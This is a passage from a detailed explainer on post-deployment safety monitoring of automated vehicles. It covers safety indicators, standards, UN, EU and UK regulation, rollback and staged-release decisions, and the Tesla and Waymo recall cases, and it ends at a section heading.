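Ratiu and colleagues then listed 11 ways the argument could fail. For example, a safety case may have too many claims for engineers to monitor them all, and losses may occur before staff finish analysing a warning. To detect such failures, they proposed eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators and the people who respond to them.

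| What the meta-SPI detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs without a breach of any lower-level SPI | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A high-level SPI breaches its threshold, but no SPI below it does | The safety case needs more low-level indicators |
| An SPI has a new breach before staff have analysed the last one | Staff cannot keep up, and the fleet needs immediate precautions |
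| Staff find no conclusive cause for a breach | The vehicles record too little for a diagnosis |
| Low-level breaches continue, but the data reveals no explanation | The analysis or the choice of indicators is poor |
| An SPI has further breaches after a response | The response did not work |
| High-level breaches still come as a surprise after engineers revise the low-level SPIs | The revised indicators do not predict trouble |
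| Breaches continue while the fleet is under restrictions | The fleet needs tighter restrictions or has to stop driving |

Some of these would need their own thresholds. Suppose an SPI is breached at random, once every 30 days on average, and each analysis takes 10 days. A new breach would then occur during about 28% of analyses by chance, so one overlap would be weak evidence that staff are falling behind. The meta-SPI for losses without warning is a lagging indicator, since someone may already have been hurt by the time it gives its first result. Ratiu and colleagues describe the set as a starting point and had not yet tested it on a fleet.

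Finding a root cause may be hardest for end-to-end systems. Japan raised this problem in a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a registry of vehicle regulations. In the rain example, the operator of such a system might be able to show that the car braked late on wet nights, but not whether it failed to detect the pedestrians.

An engineer can't tell from the argument pattern which claims to monitor first. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) start from how uncertain each claim is. They represent the uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and define SPIs to monitor for them. Their case study is a driving function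 for construction zones.

In an invented example, engineers assess the claim that a car recognises lanes closed off with cones. They assign 0.85 to "true", 0.03 to "false" and 0.12 to "unknown". An ordinary probability would have to split the 0.12 between true and false, whereas keeping it separate shows how much the team doesn't yet know. A possible defeater is that wind or traffic has knocked the cones over, and a matching SPI could count how many closed lanes cars enter per 1,000 construction zones.

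Field data can then reduce the unknown part. If three months without a breach justify 0.6 for "true" and 0.4 for "unknown", the theory's combination rule multiplies the two assessments, discards the contradictory part (0.03 × 0.6, or 0.018) and rescales the rest:

- true: (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.6) / 0.982 ≈ 0.94
- false: (0.03 × 0.4) / 0.982 ≈ 0.01
- unknown: (0.12 × 0.4) / 0.982 ≈ 0.05

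The result of the calculation depends on its starting numbers, which engineers choose largely by judgement. The rule also assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent. If the same automatic labeller produced the test results and the field data, the same fallen cones could be missing from both.

An argument that changes with field data in this way is called a dynamic safety case, a term Ratiu and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli. They add that early research did not explain how to define the monitors or connect a breach to a claim, and SPIs are one way to do both.

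### What the standards require after release

Four documents give a company most of its guidance on monitoring after release, and they cover different kinds of failure. Among them, ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera and model miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* (2023) comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

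| Document | Main tasks after release |
|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Monitor claims with leading and lagging SPIs, collect breaches and use them to improve the product |
| ISO 21448 | Run a field-monitoring process that looks for hazards nobody had identified, and reassess the risk when it finds one |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitor the AI system in operation, and approve a changed model again before release |
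| AVSC best practice | Use fleet data to confirm the initial risk assumptions, and analyse known and unknown variations in the operating environment |

UL 4600 is the most specific about SPIs. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it requires companies to link SPI data to the exact configuration that produced it, so an operator can't average the late detections of two software versions and attribute the result to the newer one. It also requires companies to consider new SPIs whenever they assess the safety impact of a software update. It strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm that followed, then recalibrating the indicators.

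A company can use these documents together. For example, field monitoring under ISO 21448 might reveal that the model detects people with umbrellas late. The company could then add an SPI for them under UL 4600 and follow ISO/PAS 8800 when it retrains the model. None of the four is a law, though a regulator or customer may require a company to follow one.

### The two UN instruments of June 2026

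On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems, in two parallel instruments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

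Regulation 185 was not in force at the start of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations notice allows objections until the end of January 2027. The regulation takes effect then unless too many countries object, though not in countries that have objected or opted out of applying it from that date.

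The GTR does not directly affect manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each member should begin that process and give written notice if it decides not to adopt the regulation. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data monitoring, and is taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working group that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

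Both instruments require an audited safety management system, a safety case, in-service monitoring and reporting, and an onboard data recorder. The draft requires manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The provisions on reportable occurrences are in Annex 3 of Regulation 185 and Annex 1 of the GTR. The forum amended the draft until June, so manufacturers should take their reporting deadlines from the adopted text rather than from summaries.

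Proposals for the accompanying guidance show which kinds of occurrence matter and where the difficulties are:

- **Collisions.** Some reporting thresholds depend on the triggers of a vehicle's crash recorder. Two industry associations warned in May 2026 that several triggers on heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A deceleration trigger is even more likely to miss a collision with a pedestrian on a lorry than on the two-tonne vehicle described earlier, because the same impact slows a 40-tonne lorry by less than 0.04 mph.
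- **Performance issues.** SAE proposed that a decline in the system's capabilities should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows one within the declared ODD. Under that wording, the 17 late detections in the rain example would not automatically count as one, because the manufacturer would first have to judge how dangerous they were.
- **Maintenance and repair.** One proposed example is a workshop that does not follow the manufacturer's repair instructions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A camera that nobody realigned after a windscreen replacement could fall under this heading.

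Manufacturers must also investigate occurrences and use the results to refine their list of hazards, as Sidley explains. If an investigation shows that rainy nights are a separate hazard, the manufacturer has to add it to the list and add an argument and evidence to the safety case that the car handles it. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would have the guidance explain more clearly how monitoring and analysis lead to system updates. The guidance creates no new obligations.

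The UN rules have no equivalent of the 2 per 10,000 threshold. A Japanese co-chair of the working group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on fixed pass-or-fail criteria. The manufacturer proposes the numbers, and the authority assesses whether they support the claim.

Parts of the system are still unsettled. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the monitoring rules, and the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. It also asked what a manufacturer should report after a car brings itself to a stop. The full guidance document went to the forum in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

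### The European Union and Britain

The EU already has binding rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in 2022 and has since amended. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted, the regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. It distinguishes in-service monitoring, which includes data from the manufacturer and other sources, from in-service reporting, the evidence the manufacturer gives to the authorities. A manufacturer may therefore hold much more data than it reports.

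The EU and UN rules also use different benchmarks. Under the 2022 EU text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. The UN benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The UN benchmark seems stricter because ordinary traffic includes tired and drunk drivers, but under the EU text, the "comparable" service for a robotaxi might be a taxi with a professional driver. The choice of benchmark affects the risk budget and every threshold engineers derive from it.

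Europe is still working out how to use field data. Connected Automated Driving reports that CERTAIN, an EU-funded project, is writing requirements for an in-service monitoring system because periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for automated driving. An annual check of brakes and lamps cannot show how often a model missed pedestrians on wet nights.

In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, proposed that automated vehicles could be required to match a competent and careful human driver, match a human driver who does not cause a fault incident, or perform better overall than the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

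The most detailed British monitoring plan comes from 2022 research for TRL by Perren and colleagues, and is not settled policy. Under this plan, the operator collects the data and the manufacturer is accountable for it. The manufacturer calculates the SPIs, and an in-use regulator develops the thresholds and compares the results with human driving. The results go back to the manufacturer to show whether its vehicles comply with the safety case it submitted for approval. TRL also proposed periodic reports to help the regulator spot trends, and enforcement powers against manufacturers or operators that do not comply.

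Britain's Law Commissions recommended that automated vehicles should not be more dangerous for any one group, such as pedestrians, even if they are safer overall. An operator would therefore need separate SPIs for each group, because a fall in passenger injuries could hide a rise in pedestrian injuries. Perren and colleagues also want comparable data on human drivers, perhaps from a study that fits cameras to ordinary cars. Without it, a regulator cannot tell whether a vehicle's rate of hard braking or close passing is better or worse than a careful human driver's.

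### Objections and replies

A company can choose thresholds that it expects to meet. In the worked example, changing the assumed chance of injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would double the threshold to 4 per 10,000, and the window with 17 late detections would pass. The usual safeguard is to fix the threshold and its derivation before collecting the data, and to have someone else approve them. Perren and colleagues would have the regulator develop the thresholds and only consult the manufacturer. The UN approach gives manufacturers more freedom. Under a guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful" benchmark, and no method would be presumed better than another. An authority that accepts this should at least ask how the result would change if each assumption were wrong by a factor of two.

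Leading indicators may also fail to predict harm. The European Commission tested some on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of human drivers in the United States that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. The results are encouraging, but vehicles about to collide are close together almost by definition. The results also may not apply to automated cars, which could keep a safe distance from other vehicles and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

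Perren and colleagues accept that nobody can establish the link between leading indicators and risk before deployment, so they want data collection to start as early as possible. The recalibration that UL 4600 recommends would help, but it would take years. At the threshold rate, a fleet with 100,000 encounters a week has 20 late detections in that time and needs almost five years to reach 5,000. The safety case predicts five injuries from those 5,000. If there are 12, the assumed chance of injury was probably too low and the threshold too high. In the meantime, the operator can check whether late detections at least correlate with near misses.

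Another risk of a dynamic safety case is that software could change the argument without anyone reviewing it. For example, a program that re-estimates the chance of injury every month would lower its estimate and raise the threshold after a lucky year without injuries, so the fleet could become less safe without breaching it. A sensible rule is to let software tighten a threshold or suspend a claim automatically, but require a named person's approval to loosen a threshold or reinstate a claim. Each version of the argument should remain on file with the data that justified it.

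Outside review can delay a fix. The Netherlands proposed to the UN working group in October 2026 that authorities regulate AI through a company's management processes, including its change control and operational monitoring, rather than approve each model update again. A company could then correct the rainy-night problem sooner, but the authority would depend on the company's process to detect whether the new model had become worse at something else.

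The hardest objection to answer is that the operator holds the data. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, suggests giving the regulator a safety case report because the full safety cases of the manufacturer and operator may be impractical to scrutinise. A summary saves work but leaves out many small decisions. If the manufacturer reclassified eight of the 17 late detections as "not plainly visible", the count would fall to nine and the report would no longer show a breach.

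External audits and the onboard recorder provide some protection. The draft GTR requires the recorder's data to be retrievable in standard formats and the manufacturer to supply the information needed to interpret it. But a recorder that saves data only around crashes and faults would have no data on most of the 17 late detections, since nobody was hurt and no part failed. To check the count, an auditor would need the raw clips from a random sample of encounters, including those the company had excluded, and would have to label them without seeing the company's results.

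## Deciding whether to restrict, patch or roll back

An operator can respond in five main ways once it confirms that a model is less safe than the safety case assumes. The times below are rough estimates for a fleet the operator owns.

| Response | Time | Evidence that justifies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a place, a type of weather or a range of speeds | Minutes | Failures cluster there, even if nobody knows why | Longer trips and lost custom |
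| Switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Failures occur only when the feature is active | The benefits of the feature |
| Roll back to the previous version | Hours to days | Failures began with the new version, and the old one handles the same scenes better | Every improvement in the new version |
| Ship a hotfix (a small, urgent update) | Days to weeks | Engineers can reproduce the failure and know its cause | Testing time, during which the fault remains |
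| Stop the fleet | Minutes | The failure could kill, and nobody can say which cars or conditions are safe | The whole service |

An operator can combine these responses, as Waymo did in recalls that involved both road restrictions and software fixes. Each response can also add risk.

A restriction may only move the risk. Suppose an operator bars its cars from six miles of motorway because the model misreads cones at roadworks, and 1,000 trips a day use eight miles of city streets instead. At the encounter and late-detection rates in the earlier risk budget, the detours add 800 pedestrian encounters a day and one late detection about every six days. The operator has to weigh this added risk against the errors the restriction avoids on the motorway. If the restriction limits cars to dry roads, they also need a rule for whether to slow down, finish the trip or pull over when rain starts during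 a trip.

Switching off a feature removes its correct actions along with its mistakes. If false alarms from automatic emergency braking cause one crash per 5 million miles, and the feature prevents one per million miles, the cars are safer with it on. A driverless car also needs an alternative to whatever is switched off. If it can no longer turn across oncoming traffic, for example, it has to take a longer route.

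A hotfix is riskier for a learned model than for ordinary code. A programmer who corrects one line can usually find out what depends on it. Retraining can change the model's output for any image, so the tests have to cover all conditions and again need tens of thousands of labelled pedestrian tracks. Changing something outside the model is often quicker. For example, lowering the confidence cut-off for pedestrians means editing one number, but it causes more needless braking.

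Simulation can shorten the testing. Motional puts each major release through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving, and it can replay an event from the road to see how new software would respond. According to UN News, the new UN rules set strict credibility criteria for virtual test tools, so a manufacturer would have to show that its simulator is a good enough substitute for road testing.

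Stopping the whole fleet can be dangerous if every car stops where it is. The operator can instead accept no new trips and let the cars finish their current ones. If 1,000 cars are on 15-minute trips, they have 7.5 minutes left on average, and at 15 mph they will drive about 1,900 more miles in total. If a fault causes three serious events per 100,000 miles, the chance of one in that distance is about 1 in 18. An immediate stop is therefore safer only if fewer than about one in 18,000 car stops leads to a serious event. A long stoppage also sends passengers back to human drivers, which raises the overall risk if the cars were safer than those drivers even with the fault.

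### Why rollback is harder than in ordinary software

Rolling back a model on a vehicle restores the old version's known faults, which may be why the company replaced it. Suppose an update removed an error that injured four people per 100 million miles and introduced one that injures three. Rolling back would cause one more injury per 100 million miles than keeping the update, even though everybody is worried about the new fault.

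The rest of the system may also have changed since the old model was released. The map may now contain lane types that the old model does not recognise, and the planner's safety margins may suit the new detector's larger boxes. Rolling back only the perception model can then produce a combination that nobody has tested. If a release changes five modules, the old and new versions can combine in 32 ways, and the company has probably tested only two of them as complete systems. Rolling back the whole release avoids that problem but also removes unrelated fixes, such as security patches.

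Rollback does not fix failures caused by a change in the world rather than in the model. With the unpainted bus lane, for example, both versions give the wrong answer. An operator can check for this by running the old version on recent recordings of the failures. It can also leave a small group of cars on the old version after each release. If failures rise in that group too, the update is probably not the cause.

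Rolling back would also have been a poor response to the late detections on rainy nights, because the company had no test evidence that an older model did better in those conditions.

### What the update rules require

In countries that approve vehicles before sale, a rollback can also change the approved configuration. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets the rules for software updates. It regulates the manufacturer's process more than the content of each update. The UK's approval authority explains in VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it audits the manufacturer's update-management system and interviews the people involved. The manufacturer needs processes to:

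- identify which other systems interact with the updated one
- confirm that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the target vehicles
- assess whether the update affects an approved system, and whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle
- record the purpose of the update, the functions it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and that the update passed its tests.

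The regulation mentions restoring an earlier version only for when an update fails or stops partway, in which case the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This clause does not cover software that installs correctly but then drives badly. The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software "to a new version", so it is unclear how the definition applies to a deliberate return to an old one. A manufacturer would be wise to check a rollback like any other update, since the same checks would catch an incompatible map or planner.

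The definition also includes changes to configuration parameters, so lowering a car's maximum speed by changing a stored setting may count as an update. A dispatcher can stop sending cars to a district without changing the cars' software.

The RXSWIN is an identifier that shows which software belongs to a given approval, and the manufacturer has to change it when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. If the faulty version came with a new RXSWIN, a rollback would have to restore the old identifier and all the software registered under it, or the car would no longer match its records. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a working-group paper interprets an amended version of the regulation as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update to registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for that system. The latest changes to the regulation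 took effect on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

Some rollbacks can't happen remotely. If an update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, the regulation allows it only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. A robotaxi company can do this at its depot, but a manufacturer would have to ask each owner to visit a workshop.

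The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update affects an approval. According to the text in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, the authority must periodically check these judgements, particularly when the manufacturer has decided not to report an update. It may check only a sample, so a wrong decision about an urgent fix could go unnoticed for some time.

### Tesla's withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

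In the United States, a company can send out a fix before filing the recall paperwork. Tesla did this in October 2021 with version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that selected customers were testing. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (NHTSA, 2021), gives an unusually detailed account of a public rollback.

On Saturday 23 October, Elon Musk said that internal tests had found 10.3 to be worse at some left turns at traffic lights and that the release would probably be delayed by a day, NDTV reported. Tesla released the software late that day. On Sunday morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* describes a Tesla that reportedly braked and tried to steer around a phantom object, nearly hitting another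 car. Its driver had not engaged Autopilot, so the fault extended beyond the feature that customers had signed up to test.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on in cars that had installed it. Tesla decided on the recall on Tuesday.

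The fault was in a connection between two computer chips. When a car woke from certain standby modes, the connection could drop, and the neural networks that process video then ran less consistently than they should. As a result, the system sometimes gave other vehicles a negative velocity, which could trigger the warnings and the braking. Although the networks' output was wrong, retraining them would not have fixed the fault.

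This kind of fault suits a quick hotfix. Engineers had a sequence of events that produced the failure before the fix but not after it. An operator whose model misses 1.2% of pedestrians instead of 0.8% has no such sequence and needs thousands of labelled examples to show that a fix works.

The response also had drawbacks. The affected cars could not use automatic emergency braking to avoid real collisions while it was off. NDTV reports that some users lost the FSD beta software altogether, and The Drive reports that many drivers panicked because they thought they had lost their place in the programme. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but its filing does not give the number of cars it rolled back. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can withdraw an update quickly than that rollback alone is enough.

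Tesla received 39 customer reports from a population it first put at 11,704 vehicles and later at 11,728. By its NHTSA filing of 29 October, only 17 vehicles still lacked the fix. The chronology includes customer reports but no telemetry alarm. Tesla might have found the problem sooner by counting emergency braking events per mile on the new version.

Tesla reacted about as quickly to a different fault in April 2026, but far more cars had the software. An engineering vehicle running a new release was slow to show its rear-view camera image, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026). Tesla halted the release that day and sent out a fix the next. The fault was a delay in the camera feed, not a perception error, and the image could be missing for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up. The recall covered 218,868 vehicles, almost 19 times as many as in 2021. Halting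 a release doesn't fix the cars that already have it, so the number of cars updated at each stage of a rollout matters as much as the speed of the response.

### Releasing to 200 vehicles first

In a staged release, the operator gives new software to a small part of the fleet and widens the release as results come in. The first stages can run without passengers. Motional promotes promising daily versions to release candidates, then puts the best one through a validation campaign before it drives on public roads without a person at the wheel.

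Suppose serious events normally occur once per 100,000 miles, and 200 vehicles drive a total of 30,000 miles a day on the new version. After 10 days, the operator expects 3 serious events if the new version is no worse than the old one, and 9 if the rate has tripled. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is λ:

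P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The probability of 7 or more events is about 3% when λ is 3 and 79% when λ is 9. An alarm at 7 would therefore rarely stop a good release, but it would miss a tripling of λ about one time in five. The table compares this test with two larger ones.

| Test | Events expected if the version is no worse | Alarm at | False alarm | Catches a doubling | Catches a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
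| 200 vehicles, 10 days | 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| 200 vehicles, 20 days | 6 | 12 | 2% | 54% | 95% |
| 600 vehicles, 10 days | 9 | 16 | 2% | 71% | 99% |

The operator can act as soon as the count reaches 7, even before the tenth day. The count can only go up, so checking it daily adds no false alarms, and at the tripled rate the seventh event comes after about eight days on average. If the test runs longer, the alarm level has to rise. With the level still at 7, a 20-day test would stop a good release 39% of the time.

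Passing a stage is weak evidence of safety. If three serious events occur in 10 days, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6 per 100,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Even a stage with no serious events shows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

A larger first stage gives an answer sooner but does not reduce the harm that occurs before then. With 2,000 vehicles instead of 200, the fleet drives the 300,000 miles in one day instead of ten, but at the tripled rate it still has nine serious events on average. A smaller stage limits the harm after an alarm. If staff take two days to investigate before they act, 200 vehicles have another 1.8 serious events on average, while 2,000 have another 18.

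Leading indicators shorten the wait because they occur more often than serious events. Suppose the vehicles brake hard once per 1,000 miles, which is 100 times the rate of serious events. We would then expect the 200 vehicles to brake hard six times in a fifth of a day, while six serious events would take 20 days. If the rate of hard braking also triples, an alarm set at 12 cases will detect the increase within that fifth of a day 95% of the time.

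However, the two rates may not rise together. If serious events triple but hard braking rises by only 20%, detecting the rise in hard braking with a similar false-alarm rate takes about 10 days. Hard braking could even fall if the new version detects fewer pedestrians, because the car doesn't brake for people it hasn't detected. A worsening leading indicator is therefore a good reason to halt a release, but a steady or improving one isn't enough to justify widening the release ahead of schedule.

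To keep the comparison fair, the operator should also pick the 200 vehicles at random from every depot and compare them with the rest of the fleet on the same days. If all 200 worked in one district, the effects of a wet week there could be mistaken for a software fault.

Some faults are too rare to show up reliably in a small rollout stage. Tesla's 39 reports came from 11,728 cars, or about one per 300. Over the same period, a first stage of 200 cars would have had a roughly even chance of producing no reports. Each later stage therefore needs its own alarm and enough time for reports to trigger it, even if the first stage went well.

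### Weighing severity, confidence and reversibility

An operator often has to act before it knows whether a fault is real. The decision depends on how much harm the fault could do, how confident the operator is that it exists, and how easily the operator could undo the response. Suppose a fleet that drives 300,000 miles a day normally has three serious events a day, and there is a 10% chance that a new version has tripled that to nine. Each day of waiting then adds an expected 0.6 serious events. That risk is enough to justify a restriction that the operator can lift the next day, but perhaps not a rollback that takes days and brings back old faults.

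In the table below, confidence is low after a single alarm or report, and high when a second kind of evidence, such as labelled clips or a replay, confirms it.

| Possible harm | Confidence | Do now, because it is easy to undo | Do after further checks, because it is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | Low | Halt the release and exclude the conditions in which the event occurred. If nobody can identify them, stop the affected cars | Prepare a rollback and test it on recent recordings |
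| Death or serious injury | High | Stop every car that may have the fault, or exclude the conditions if they are clear | Roll back if the old version is safer overall. Otherwise, ship a hotfix |
| Minor injury or damage | Low | Halt the release and label more clips | Nothing yet |
| Minor injury or damage | High | Restrict the cars or switch off the feature | Ship a hotfix, or roll back if the old version is clearly better |
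| Discomfort or delay | Low | Log the event | Nothing yet |
| Discomfort or delay | High | Keep driving and watch for a change in severity | Correct it in the next regular release |

In this table, the late detections on rainy nights fall under "possible serious injury" with high confidence. Because it is clear which conditions they occur in, a speed limit can replace a full stop while engineers work on a fix.

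A safety engineer on duty should be able to act alone to restrict or stop cars at any hour, without first convincing the team that built the software. Lifting the restriction should require a separate group to review the evidence, because every day of delay costs money, which gives the people who want the service back a reason to read the evidence optimistically.

Motional describes a grounding policy that can apply to one vehicle, part of the fleet or a wider operation. Triggers include suspected software failures, poor connectivity and safety concerns about a vehicle's behaviour. Operations resume only after the company has evaluated the problem, mitigated it and authorised the return. A Safety Review Board of company leaders decides whether to release software and which remaining risks are acceptable. Any employee can file a "Red Button" report to urge a stop, but the report goes through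 a review, so it does not ground the fleet by itself. The document does not specify who can order an immediate stop or whether a commercial manager could reverse one.

A regulator can overrule the operator. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and driving weather when public safety requires it. These limits are much the same as those an operator would impose itself, and they give the regulator an option between doing nothing and suspending a permit. The new rules also require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which gives the department some of the leading indicators it would need to act before a serious crash. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, an approval authority can withdraw a manufacturer's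 update-management certificate if it no longer meets the requirements. Withdrawal is a slow way to deal with one bad release, because vehicles already approved keep their approval when the certificate merely expires, and the faulty software stays on the road until someone restricts, replaces or removes it.

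## What the Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026 show

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. The best-documented ones involve cars that drove past stopped school buses, a car that drove into floodwater, and cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo dated the events and its decisions in the filings, so outsiders can check how quickly it restricted its cars, how long it took to change the software, and whether the faults came back.

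### What a US recall filing is

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA in a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. The report covers the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. A recall does not have to take any vehicle off the road or bring it to a workshop. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software itself, so it has no other owners to notify.

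The manufacturer writes the report and NHTSA publishes it, so the chronology is the company's own account. According to NHTSA's letter about the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the company must file an amended report if the first one lacks a remedy. It must also send eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it empty in the school-bus and flood reports and in the first freeway report, so readers have to infer which component failed from the rest of each report.

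A recall's filing date is a poor guide to when the fault began or ended. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025) was filed in May 2025 but covers only software older than a release of 7 November 2024. The regulator's reply, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (NHTSA, 2025), gives the defect in its title. By contrast, Waymo had a finished remedy for only one of the two recalls it filed on 19 November 2026, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Both recalls appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

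| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E034 | May 2025 | 1,212 | Car may hit a roadway barrier | Newer software |
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Car drives on past a stopped school bus | Hotfix, already on every car |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slows for a flooded lane but does not stop | Restrictions only |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Car enters freeway construction zones | Restrictions, with new software on the way |
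| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Car enters closed freeway lanes | Freeway halt only |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Car does not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Update, completed on 6 November |

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer at an intersection, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The software may have stopped tracking the officer and discarded the instruction as well, but the news reports do not identify the component at fault.

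### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars began failing to stay stopped after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) explains that the release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the change, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

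Perception seems to have worked, because the cars were stopping or had stopped for the school buses. The failure was in prediction and in a planning rule that prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. This kind of regression can occur even when each module passes its own tests, and an audit of how well the cars detected school buses would not have revealed it.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, about a week after the broad release. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus's arm had retracted. If a small group of cars ran the release in late August and early September, they may have met too few stopped school buses to reveal the problem.

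Waymo said it identified this event through field monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news and opened a preliminary evaluation, its first stage of defect investigation, on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, that came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

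These accounts are compatible, since one concerns how Waymo found out and the other how the regulator did. They may describe the same bus, although the car in Waymo's account slowed to 5 mph and the one in Atlanta first stopped. An outsider can't judge the monitoring without knowing when Waymo first noticed the event, and the recall report doesn't give that date. Waymo wrote only that its engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. If that analysis began early in the month, Waymo detected the problem before the news coverage and the investigation, but if it began after 17 October, they may have prompted it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident.

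People outside the company also produced evidence. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by late November, though some may have had other causes.

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix instead of waiting for the next regular release. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

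Restricting when the cars drove could have reduced the risk while engineers worked on the fix. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students travelled to and from school, but the recall report mentions no such pause. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) whether Waymo had paused its cars during those hours, had a software fix and would file a recall. By then the hotfix had been on every car for a week. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

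### A wrong answer from Michigan

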